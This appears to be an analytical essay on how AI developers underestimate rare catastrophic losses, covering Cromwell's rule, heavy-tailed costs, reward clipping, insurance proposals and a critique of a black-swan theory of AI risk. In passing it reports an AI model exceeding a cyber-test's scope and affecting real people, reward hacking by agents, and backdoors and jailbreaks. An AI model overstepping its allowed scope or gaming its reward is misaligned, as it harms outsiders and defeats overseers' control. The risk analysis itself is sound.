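New evidence can raise a probability that is much too small, but not one that is exactly zero. Cromwell's rule is therefore to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

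Under Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a hypothesis given a probability of zero stays at zero. The theorem multiplies the old odds of a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an operator gives a one in a million chance that an AI agent can delete a company's backups. A strange entry then appears in the logs that is 1,000 times likelier if the agent has this ability. The probability rises to about 1 in 1,000. A second, independent entry of the same strength raises it to about 50%, and a third to 99.9%. An operator who started at zero would still be at zero after all three entries, and would have to blame each one on something else, such as a faulty log.

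A sufficiently shocked operator would abandon the original assumption, but a program that updates probabilities by this formula would keep it. A nonzero prior probability can also be too small. A prior of 10⁻¹³⁸, roughly what the bell curve gives for a 25-sigma day, satisfies Cromwell's rule, but the operator would need 46 log entries of the same strength to bring it to even odds. An event missing from the list has no probability to update until someone adds it.

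### The objection from paralysis

If nobody may use zero, every imaginable disaster gets some probability. Some are so terrible that even a tiny probability seems to forbid anything that might cause them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to judge warnings about AI and other dangers, discusses this objection under the name "Pascal's mugging". The name comes from a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be a fair answer in the public debate about AI, but it doesn't help a company that honestly estimates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe from its own product.

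Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel. This argument is convincing for pencils but doesn't apply to an AI agent that can change prescriptions in a hospital, because there is an obvious way the agent could kill patients. Leaving the agent switched off may also lead to deaths, if it would have caught doctors' mistakes, but those risks have different sizes and someone has to compare them.

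The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1, which limits how much probability an analyst can assign to imagined disasters. Suppose an analyst gives some far-fetched kind of disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance, then invents a million mutually exclusive stories about how it might happen. On average, each story gets a probability of at most one in a billion. Adding another story would leave less probability for the others without changing the total, unless it came with a reason to think the whole category more likely.

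A non-zero probability does not oblige anyone to act. If an accident would cost $1 billion and has a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is $1,000. A check that prevents the accident is worth buying at $100 but not at $1 million. If the probability were set to zero, even the $100 check would look like a waste of money.

These replies do not answer the objection when a claimed harm has no upper limit. Someone can always describe a disaster large enough to outweigh its improbability, and decision theorists do not agree on how to respond. The harm from most accidents with deployed AI systems does have a limit, even if it is a high one, so the ordinary method of weighing harm by its probability still works for them.

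A psychological version of the problem may be more common. Slovic and colleagues recount that leading researchers in genetic engineering publicly raised the remote risk of newly created organisms escaping, and soon regretted it. Newspapers gave most space to the most frightening stories, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and critics attacked the scientists who had urged caution. The experiment in Haifa found that people who read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight. A company that has to publish its list of hazards therefore has a motive to leave out the improbable ones.

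## How a possible catastrophe is given too small a cost

A company can estimate the probability of a disaster correctly and still make the wrong choice if it underestimates the damage. An example with invented numbers helps to separate this error from a wrong estimate of the probability.

Suppose an AI agent handles routine office tasks, such as paying invoices and tidying shared files. For each task, it can act at once or ask an employee first. Acting at once is worth $1.00 to the company, while asking first is worth $0.90 because the employee's time costs $0.10. But acting at once also carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a $50 million loss, such as from destroying records that nobody can restore. If the agent asks, the employee notices the danger and prevents the loss.

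The expected value of a choice is its average result over a very large number of repetitions. For acting at once, it is:

$1.00 − (1/10,000,000 × $50,000,000) = $1.00 − $5.00 = −$4.00

The agent should therefore ask. It will act without asking if its developers set the probability to zero, or if they get the probability right but set the loss too low, at $50,000.

| Developers' estimate | Apparent value of acting | Value of asking | Agent's choice |
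|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures correct | −$4.00 | $0.90 | ask |
| Probability taken as zero | $1.00 | $0.90 | act |
| Loss taken as $50,000 | $0.995 | $0.90 | act |

Developers who make both errors have to correct both, since either alone is enough to make the agent act. Experience probably won't help them, because there is a 90% chance that the loss never happens over a million tasks, and in that case acting will have earned the company $100,000 more than asking.

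The developers don't need to know the exact size of the loss. At a probability of 1 in 10 million, asking is the better choice whenever the loss exceeds $1 million, so they could underestimate a $50 million loss almost fiftyfold and still choose correctly. But an estimate of $50,000, which is too low by a factor of 1,000, would lead them to the wrong choice.

### Harms missing from the objective

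Developers often train or instruct an AI system to maximise a score. If the office agent's score counts completed tasks and speed but not the state of the company's records, then destroying the records does not lower the score.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study such omissions mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the score is as high as possible.

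Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could take a little more from it, spend the resources on an attribute the score includes, and get a higher score.

A minimum may be harmless, so the second theorem identifies when the person must end up worse off. If no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while overall welfare stays above a given level, however low, then maximising any incomplete score will eventually push welfare below that level, provided that the missing attributes can fall far enough. (Formally, the set of achievable states with at least that much welfare must be compact, which means closed and bounded.) Conversely, where the compactness condition fails, the robot can maximise some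 incomplete score without this result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the score, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

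Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can go below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four are at 5, which makes 20. A system that scored all four would stop there, but this one scores only revenue and engagement, so it continues until they are at about 7.1 each and the others are at zero, for a total of 14.1. Its own score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. A designer who checked early on would have seen the score and the real value improve together.

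The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Real agents don't usually optimise without limit, and an office agent, for example, stops when it finishes a task. The theorems also describe gradual loss more than sudden disaster. They give good support to the claim that a system will sacrifice whatever its score omits, but provide little information about how often the result is a catastrophe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can benefit, at least in theory, by revising the score at regular intervals. This might help with the website, because its designers could notice well-being falling over several months, but it would be too late for the office's records, whose destruction would be the first sign of trouble. Another approach is to limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among the works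 that discuss this approach.

Listing every harm would not be enough if the harms were weighted wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward for reaching a goal, but must then wait a long time in an ordinary state before trying again. The designers mistakenly give a twentieth of that reward for each step at an intermediate stage. If the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, an agent that pursues the goal averages about 0.1 points per step. An agent that stays at the intermediate stage gets 5 points per step, so it never goes on to the goal.

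### Ceilings on the worst outcomes

A risk assessment that includes a harm may still cap its cost. Many organisations sort incidents into a few levels of severity, and the top level has to cover everything from a serious loss to a disaster. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports about misbehaving AI agents. It rates 1,468 as negligible, 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant and 121 as severe, and leaves 27 unrated. "Severe" means irreversible or critical harm, which could describe both the loss of one person's photographs and the loss of a hospital's patient records.

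The reports are unverified, and a language model assigned the severity levels, but they show how much the scoring matters. If an analyst gives the levels 1 to 4 points and adds them up, the severe cases make up 7% of the total. If each level counts as ten times worse than the one below, the severe cases make up 61%.

Clipping has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. Very large rewards can make training unstable, so developers sometimes cap them. When DeepMind's researchers trained a program to play Atari games in the 2010s, they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. This is harmless in an arcade game, but if the office agent's developers capped losses at $50,000, the agent would learn that acting is worth $0.995, even if its training included the disaster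 at the right frequency.

The law also limits how much a company's owners can lose. Shareholders can usually lose no more than they invested, and a bankrupt company can't pay its debts in full. Suppose the company that owns the office agent has $400,000 in assets and would owe its customers the $50 million. The company's expected loss is $0.04 per task, so acting is worth $0.96 to its owners and asking is worth $0.90. The owners have calculated correctly, but customers who assumed the company could compensate them face a black swan.

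A company can promise to cover unlimited losses without having the money to pay for them. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its IPO prospectus, which are promises to cover other parties' losses whatever the amount. The same filing warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

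### Averages from too few losses

An analyst may estimate the expected size of the next loss by averaging past losses. If the losses are heavy-tailed, this average is usually too low.

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. Suppose that every incident costs at least $1,000, and that the probability of a cost above x dollars is:

P(cost > x) = (1,000 / x)^1.1

About 8% of incidents then cost more than $10,000, and about 1 in 2,000 costs more than $1 million. A smaller exponent, here 1.1, gives a heavier tail, making extreme costs more common. If the exponent is above 1, the true average is the minimum cost × exponent / (exponent − 1), or $11,000 here.

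Suppose the analyst has records of 100 incidents. There is a 50% chance that none of them cost more than about $92,000. But incidents above that size contribute 64% of the true average of $11,000, and without them the recorded losses will average only about $4,000. The other half of samples include at least one larger loss, and a few have averages far above $11,000. The errors cancel across all possible samples, but an analyst has only one sample, and its average will probably be too low.

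If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. But real losses have an upper limit, since a war can't kill more people than there are. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) describes a way to use that limit. The analyst stretches the scale so that the limit lies at infinity, fits a Pareto-type tail to the stretched data, and converts the result back to the original scale. This gives a finite "shadow mean", so called because it isn't visible in the data.

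*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to wars and finds a shadow mean almost three times the sample average when smaller conflicts are included. For conflicts with more than 10,000 victims, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives a sample average of about 9 million deaths and an estimated true average of about 31 million. About 96% of these conflicts fall below the estimated true average, so someone could study many wars without finding one that reached it.

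An error of this size would matter a great deal to an insurer setting a premium, but it would not change the office agent's choice. A $50 million loss underestimated threefold would still be estimated at about $17 million, far above $1 million. The developers would be wrong by a factor of 1,000 only if the tail were much heavier, they had far fewer records or they made some additional mistake.

### Apollo Research's coding sessions

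Evidence on how the cost of AI agents' mistakes is distributed is recent. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, December 2026) estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in each of 25,400 coding-agent sessions at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total cost, and the costliest 1% for 20%.

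For comparison, if costs followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the costliest 10% would make up about 33% of the total and the costliest 1% about 6%. The researchers found that an exponential curve fits much worse than either a Pareto distribution or a "cutoff" Pareto, which resembles the ordinary Pareto for moderate costs but falls much faster at very high ones.

Both curves fit the existing sessions well, but their predictions differ widely for larger numbers of sessions. With 10,000 times as many sessions, or 254 million, the costliest would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the ordinary one. Under an ordinary Pareto with an exponent of 2, for example, that increase in sessions would make the typical largest loss 100 times larger, whereas under the cutoff version the largest loss hardly grows once it has passed the cutoff.

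Developers report that recent models misbehave less often. Scheurer and colleagues question how reassuring this is, because tests and training mostly target common failures that do little harm. Suppose one version of an agent makes 1,000 mistakes costing $10 each and one costing $50,000. The next version makes 500 of the small mistakes and two of the large ones. The number of mistakes has roughly halved, but their total cost has risen from $60,000 to $105,000.

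The analysis is good evidence that the cost of agents' mistakes is unevenly distributed, at least in one organisation's coding work. It is weaker evidence that rare events dominate the total, because the top 1% accounted for only 20% of the cost in the recorded sessions and the claim therefore depends on the extrapolation. The costs are also estimates, and if the researchers underestimated the largest ones, rare events would account for more of the total.

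The sessions provide almost no information about catastrophes. Even $760,000 is less than a sixtieth of the office agent's $50 million loss. A disaster might also happen in a way that none of the 25,400 sessions involved, such as many agents making the same mistake at once, and then neither curve would apply.

### Losses that fall on other people

A company may know the full cost of an accident and still count only its own share. If outsiders bore 99% of the office agent's $50 million loss, the company would lose $500,000. Acting would then be worth $0.95 to the company, so the company would have no financial reason to make the agent ask. This can happen even when the company has plenty of money, if nobody makes it pay for the outsiders' losses.

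When Waymo's cars held up an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut, most of the risk fell on people who were not Waymo's customers. A system can also affect outsiders before it is in normal use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test of the model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

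Lawsuits and fines can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. But victims first have to discover what harmed them and prove who was responsible, which is harder when the damage is spread thinly over millions of people. A regulator can take everyone's losses into account, but it needs an estimate of them to do so.

### Carpenter's proposal to price hypothetical disasters

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a way to get such estimates. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The proposal is modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after the attacks of 11 September led many insurers to stop covering terrorism. Under the programme, the Treasury shares very large losses with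 insurers and collects data on their exposure.

Such an exercise would address several of the errors above. Someone would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that had never happened, so they could not simply average past losses. The estimate could include harm to outsiders if the government asked for it. Otherwise, insurers might report only what they would have to pay under their policies, which are also capped.

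Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Dattani (2026) suggests in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the leading AI companies should instead fund a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. With their own money at stake, the companies would have a reason to examine each other's risks closely, but they might also prefer low estimates that kept their contributions down.

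One objection is that insurance prices for AI disasters would be guesswork. Engineers can calculate how far the blast from a truck bomb would reach, and insurers know which buildings they cover within that distance. Nobody has comparable data for an AI agent that corrupts the records of a thousand hospitals. The probability of such an event is even harder to estimate than the damage, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. An insurer may go bankrupt if its estimate is ten times too low, but nobody will buy the policy if the estimate is ten times too high.

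This is a serious problem for selling insurance, but less so for deciding on precautions. Estimating the damage in a described scenario doesn't require a probability, and even a very rough estimate can be useful. Suppose that ten insurers put the office agent's worst loss at anywhere from $5 million to $500 million. At a probability of 1 in 10 million, every one of these estimates is high enough that the agent should ask first. If the estimates ran from $100,000 to $100 million, they wouldn't settle whether the agent should ask, but the company would know that it had to study the loss more closely before letting the agent act alone.

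Insurers' guesses can also do harm. If the insurers all relied on the same mistaken assumption and put the loss at $50,000, the company could cite an official figure to justify the wrong choice. Insurers can also price only the scenarios someone has thought to describe to them, so the exercise would help with dismissed events and some unknown knowns, but not with unknown unknowns.

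## The argument that black swans can arise in an unchanging world

The disaster can surprise the office agent's developers even if the agent's world never changes. The chance of destroying the records is 1 in 10 million on every task, and the loss is always $50 million. Lee and colleagues build a general theory for such cases. They note that most algorithms designed to prevent black swans assume a changing environment, and propose that black swans can also arise in an unchanging one when people misjudge how likely an event is and how much it matters.

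### The office agent as a Markov decision process

The theory describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the office agent, the states could be "records intact" and "records destroyed", and the actions "act" and "ask". While the records are intact, acting has a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying them, and asking never does. The rewards are $1.00 for acting, $0.90 for asking and −$50 million for destroyed records.

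A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always ask", and its value is the average total reward from following it. An MDP is stationary, or "unchanging", if its probabilities and rewards are the same at every step. Outcomes can still vary in a stationary world, just as a die shows different numbers while its odds stay the same.

### The real, perceived and estimated worlds

Lee and colleagues compare three MDPs. The first is the real world. The second is the world as people perceive it, with distorted probabilities and rewards. The third is the world as people estimate it from data, which they see only through that distorted perception.

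The cap on losses described earlier illustrates all three. Suppose the office agent's training counts every loss above $50,000 as $50,000, and the agent has completed a million tasks without an accident.

| Version of the world | Value of acting, per task |
|---|---|
| Real | −$4.00 |
| Perceived, with losses capped at $50,000 | $0.995 |
| Estimated from a million tasks without a loss | $1.00 |

The perception error, the difference between the real and perceived values, is $4.995. The estimation error, the difference between the perceived and estimated values, is half a cent.

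### Two distortions and a definition

Two functions turn the real world into the perceived one. The probability distortion function, w, leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged but gives rare losses less weight than their real probability. The value distortion function, u, exaggerates small losses and can shrink very large ones, but it never makes a worse outcome look better than a milder one. Lee and colleagues take both functions from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles.

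In their definition, a state and an action together form a black swan if they meet two conditions:

1. People see the loss as much milder than it is. If R is the true reward, a large negative number, then R − u(R) < −C, where C is some large amount.
2. The event is possible but people perceive it as impossible. Its true probability is above zero and below a small limit ε, but w gives it no weight at all.

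The capped loss meets the first condition for any C below $49.95 million, since −$50,000,000 − (−$50,000) = −$49,950,000. It fails the second because the agent can still learn the correct probability. If the developers instead know the loss but assume the probability is zero, only the second condition holds. Either mistake is enough to make the agent act, but neither produces a black swan under this definition. Jin and Lee's broader definition covers both.

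### The five theorems

Lee and colleagues prove five theorems about these worlds. In words, they are:

1. If there is only one decision to make, distorted perception doesn't change which choice looks best.
2. The same is true over any number of steps if the world has only two states.
3. With three states and two steps, there are some probabilities and rewards for which the policy that looks best is not the best, even if people perceive every reward correctly.
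4. As people collect more data, their estimates approach the perceived world. Under certain conditions, the perceived world still differs from the real one by at least a fixed amount.
5. The longer an agent operates, the likelier it is to meet a black swan, so people should correct their perceptions more often where black swans are more probable.

The fifth theorem's formula is wrong. For a black swan with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, it implies a 50% chance of encountering one after a single step. The usual calculation, which assumes independent steps, gives 693 steps for this case and about 6.9 million tasks for the office agent. The idea behind the theorem is sound but hard to apply, because a developer who perceives an event as impossible has no probability to put into the formula.

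### More data and the same mistake

The fourth theorem matters most for AI developers, who often respond to doubts about a system by collecting more data. After 10 billion tasks, the office agent would have destroyed the records about 1,000 times. Because each disaster entered its training as a $50,000 loss, it would estimate the value of acting at very close to $0.995 and would still act. The extra data would have almost eliminated the estimation error but left the perception error at $4.995.

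The theorem also includes a formula for the smallest possible perception error. Apart from a constant factor, it is:

[(M − B) × p − B × ε] × (M − B) × C / M²

Here M is the largest possible loss, B is the size at which people start to underestimate losses by more than C, p is the lowest probability of any black swan, and ε is the limit below which an event counts as rare. The bound rises with the size of the misjudgment and with the probability of the rarest black swan. Lee and colleagues say only that it holds "under specific conditions", but one of these must be strict, because p can't exceed ε and so the first bracket is positive only if B is less than half of M. If people badly misjudge only the very largest losses, the formula guarantees nothing, even if their error is enormous.

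More importantly, the theorem assumes that the data are distorted in the same way as the beliefs. This is true of the capped losses, and of an incident report in which staff describe a near-disaster as a minor delay. But if the office agent's developers recorded the true size of each loss, more data would eventually correct their mistake. The theorem is therefore a reason to check how a company records its incidents, but it doesn't show that learning from experience fails in general.

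Lee and colleagues also object to existing methods for making agents cautious. One method is to prepare for the worst case, but an agent that considered every conceivable disaster would hardly do anything. Another is to penalise variance, a measure of how widely results spread, but they argue that black swans are too rare to affect it much. In the office example, however, the rare accident greatly increases the true variance, giving the result of acting a standard deviation of about $15,800 per task, compared with a usual gain of $1.00. But developers who measured the spread before the first accident would find none, so the method would still fail in practice.

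### The robustness gap

Jin and Lee use the theory to define the robustness gap, which is the real value of the best policy minus the real value of the policy that looks best to whoever is choosing. If the office agent's developers treat the probability of disaster as zero, acting looks best but is worth −$4.00, while asking is worth $0.90, so the gap is $4.90 per task.

They also derive a lower limit for the gap from three quantities:

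- c, the difference between the perceived and real value of the chosen policy. Acting looks worth $1.00 and is worth −$4.00, so c is $5.00.
- e, the same difference for the policy that is really best. The developers value asking correctly, so e is zero.
- d, how much better the chosen policy looks than the one that is really best. Acting looks $0.10 better than asking, so d is $0.10.

The gap is at least c − (d + e), which is $5.00 − $0.10 = $4.90. In this example, the gap equals that minimum.

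The algebra is correct, but it assumes that c is large, meaning that people have badly misjudged the policy they chose. The result shows the consequences of such a mistake but doesn't show that anyone has made it. If the developers put the loss at $5 million, a tenth of the true figure, acting would look worth $0.50 and the agent would ask, so there would be no gap despite their serious error.

A gap can also come from too much caution. Suppose the true probability of disaster were one in a trillion, but the developers still believed it was one in 10 million. The agent would ask every time and lose about $0.10 per task. Over a billion tasks, this would cost about $100 million, twice as much as the disaster, and no black swan would have occurred.

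### Are black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee argue that black swans are inevitable in sufficiently complex AI systems, based partly on a stronger version of the third theorem. They write that in any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct perceived probabilities and rewards that make a catastrophic policy look best. They conclude from this that a black swan "thereby occurs with non-zero probability".

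The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem proves only that a disastrous set of beliefs can exist. It does not show that the people running a particular system hold such beliefs, or how likely they are to. If they perceive the world accurately, there is no gap, however many states and steps the system has.

The argument is stronger once developers have made a dangerous mistake, though the mistake itself was not inevitable. If the office agent always acts, it has a 99.995% chance of destroying the records at least once in 100 million tasks, so the accident is close to inevitable for a widely used system.

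Jin and Lee offer two further reasons. The first is that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least one side must be wrong. But the mistaken side may be the more cautious one, may not be in charge of any system, or may have made an error too small to change a decision.

Their other reason is historical. In 2014 researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Others later did the same with physical objects, and hid "backdoors" in models during training so that a chosen signal would trigger bad behaviour. According to Jin and Lee, people considered each type of attack unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated it. This is good evidence that more surprises will come, but the attacks were mostly laboratory demonstrations, not catastrophes. Jin and Lee also call jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions,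 a perfect illustration of a black swan. But they mention elsewhere that new jailbreaks often appear within days of an update, which makes them too predictable to be black swans.

### One decision can be enough

The office agent makes one choice, whether to act or ask, and developers who take the probability of disaster as zero get that choice wrong. This is a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' suggestion that a short series of decisions may reduce the effect of human irrationality, which makes the first two theorems seem somewhat reassuring.

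The first theorem avoids this problem by giving each action a single reward. If the reward is −$4.00 for acting and $0.90 for asking, no function that preserves the order of rewards can make acting look better than asking. But −$4.00 is already an average calculated with the correct probability, so developers who have the probability wrong would calculate a different reward.

One of their own examples raises the same difficulty. A person faces a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and can insure against it for $15. The average loss without insurance is only $10, but Lee and colleagues say that most people would pay. In the slides for a talk, *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), they set this example beside the first theorem and explain that u keeps the outcomes in order, so losing $1,000 still looks worse than losing $15, which looks worse than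 losing nothing. That is true, but the person is choosing between a certain loss of $15 and a gamble, and distorted perception can reverse the order of those two options.

Lee and colleagues could answer that the third theorem covers the insurance decision because they model it with two steps and three states. But almost any risky choice can be modeled that way. The first theorem would then apply only to choices that have no risk or whose risk has already been averaged correctly, so it would offer no reassurance about short decisions.

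The second theorem has a similar weakness. Its proof assumes that rewards come only at the end and that w always gives more weight to a more probable event. The first assumption fails for the office agent, which earns a reward for every task, so two states are enough for a serious mistake. The second assumption conflicts with the definition of a black swan, which requires w to give a possible event the same weight as an impossible one.

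### What people do with rare losses

Prospect theory gives weak support to the claim that people underweight rare losses. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the source of the theory's standard curves, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts. For the median student, a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the gamble's expected loss was $4. The students were risk-averse in 80% of the choices involving improbable losses.

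Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. Someone who followed their curves would pay up to about $26 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, so they would buy the insurance for $15. Kahneman and Tversky had already suggested in *Prospect theory* (1979) that overweighting low probabilities helps explain the appeal of insurance.

Lee and colleagues' function has the opposite shape for losses. If it weights a 1% chance at less than 1%, and their value function shrinks large losses, then going without insurance looks better than paying $15. Their definitions therefore predict the opposite of the choice in their own example. An appendix to their paper lists three cases meant to show how people come to see rare events as unlikely or impossible. One is a worker in a dangerous job who has never seen an accident. In the other two, fear of plane crashes and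 the popularity of lottery tickets, people overestimate the chance of a rare event.

However, the evidence doesn't rule out their view. Tversky and Kahneman write that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them entirely, and that their curve fits well only between 5% and 95%. A probability of 1 in 10 million is far below that range. In the sampling experiment in Haifa, people who learned the odds from experience gave rare losses too little weight.

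Prospect theory gives better support for the claim about large losses. On the fitted value curve, a $50 million loss counts as about $13 million. This figure is unreliable because the students considered losses of at most $400. Even if it were right, the office agent would still choose to ask, because asking is better whenever the perceived loss exceeds $1 million.

The wider hypothesis does not depend on these curves. Whatever their attitude to gambles, an engineer can mistakenly arrive at a probability near zero by leaving a branch off a fault tree or by multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that share a power supply.

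### States that nobody has thought of

Unknown unknowns are a problem for the theory because it assumes that the real and perceived worlds contain the same states. If people don't know about a state, Lee and colleagues add it to the perceived world with its true reward and set the probability of reaching it to zero. This predicts people's behaviour correctly for the moment, since a state with zero probability doesn't affect any decision.

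But someone who has never thought of a danger, unlike someone who has dismissed it, has to add it to the event space before giving it a probability. Lee and colleagues' theorems do not describe how this addition happens.

Jin and Lee's treatment of unknown states also conflicts with their definition of a black swan. The added state has its true reward in the perceived world, so nobody sees the loss as milder than it is, and the definition's first condition fails. An unknown unknown is therefore not a black swan under their definition, yet they cite this case for the claim that black swans can emerge from unknown unknowns in unchanging conditions. The formal model fits dismissed events much better than unknown unknowns.

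### Lehman Brothers

Lee and colleagues introduce their hypothesis with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. They write that it failed within 72 hours "without any precursor", and that only investors' perception of the bank changed during that time. As evidence, they cite a US government measure of the bank's capacity to absorb losses, which stayed at 11.7%.

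Lehman's bankruptcy had many precursors. CNNMoney (2010) reports that it came at the end of a 95% fall in the firm's share price. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the market for Lehman's mortgage-related securities deteriorated during 2008, the firm suffered huge losses, and banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup demanded more collateral for their loans. The 72 hours were mostly a weekend, when an official figure may stay the same only because nobody recalculates it.

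Investors misperceived Lehman partly because it misled them. Anton Valukas, a lawyer appointed by the bankruptcy court, investigated the collapse and published his findings in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010). Accounting Today's *Lehman’s Accounting Sleight of Hand Was Less Than Magical* summarises his finding that Lehman made its debts look smaller with a device called Repo 105, which removed $50 billion of assets from its accounts at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. The Economist (2010) describes his finding that Lehman had a pool of cash and securities meant to keep it going through 12 months of stress, but part of the pool already served as collateral for its clearing banks. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity* adds that the bank did not disclose this to analysts or to its own directors. Even an investor with perfectly accurate attitudes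 to probability and loss would have reached the wrong conclusion from those accounts.

Lehman also fits poorly with a theory that separates the world from people's perception of it. A bank that depends on short-term loans can survive only while lenders trust it. When they lose confidence and withdraw their money, its real chance of failing goes up. A change in perceptions alone during those 72 hours would therefore have changed Lehman's situation.

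### What survives

The hypothesis itself is correct, since it claims only that black swans can arise in an unchanging world, and one clear case proves that. The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a better case than Lehman, because the lithium-7 reaction the scientists overlooked had been possible all along. Lee and colleagues give another good case in an appendix. In 1961 Victor Prather took part in a balloon flight to 113,720 feet to test a pressure suit. After coming down in the ocean, he opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air, then slipped into the water during the rescue. His suit filled and he drowned. Water could always enter an open suit, but the planners had treated the faceplate as a minor detail.

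Whether a black swan belongs to a changing or an unchanging world depends on the period considered. Lee and colleagues prove that any black swan counts as the unchanging kind over some period, which can be as short as a single step. So even a disaster caused by a sudden change in the world would qualify at the moment it happened. The hypothesis is informative only if the world stays the same long enough that people could have found their mistake.

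Developers often monitor a deployed system for drift, which occurs when its inputs no longer resemble the data it learned from. If the office agent's tasks stay the same, a drift monitor will never raise an alarm, and the agent will continue to act without asking. To find the error, someone would have to compare the $50,000 in the training data with what the company would really lose if its records were gone.

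## Why passing safety tests says little about failures nobody has seen

Before releasing the office agent, its developers would probably test it. Suppose it completes 10,000 test tasks without destroying any records. The developers infer that its failure rate is very low, and therefore that it is safe to deploy. People make the same argument about medicines, lifts and aircraft, and it is often a good one, but it has several premises:

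- The tests resemble real use.
- Testers recognise a failure when it occurs.
- The trials are independent, so that each one adds information.
- The system behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- The failure rate that the tests establish is low enough for the scale of use.

Checking the premise about scale takes only arithmetic. For rare catastrophes it usually fails, even if all the others are true.

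### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one task. If the tests are independent, the probability of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set the probability of a clean run at 5%:

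(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, developers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the developers knew before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

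*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) credits this "rule of three" to medical statisticians writing in the early 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications. A surgeon who has operated on 30 patients without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 10%.

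The office agent destroys the records once in 10 million tasks. If its users give it 10 million tasks a month, it causes one disaster a month on average.

| Clean tests | Chance that this many tests miss the fault | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Disasters a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 90% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 30 million | 5% | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
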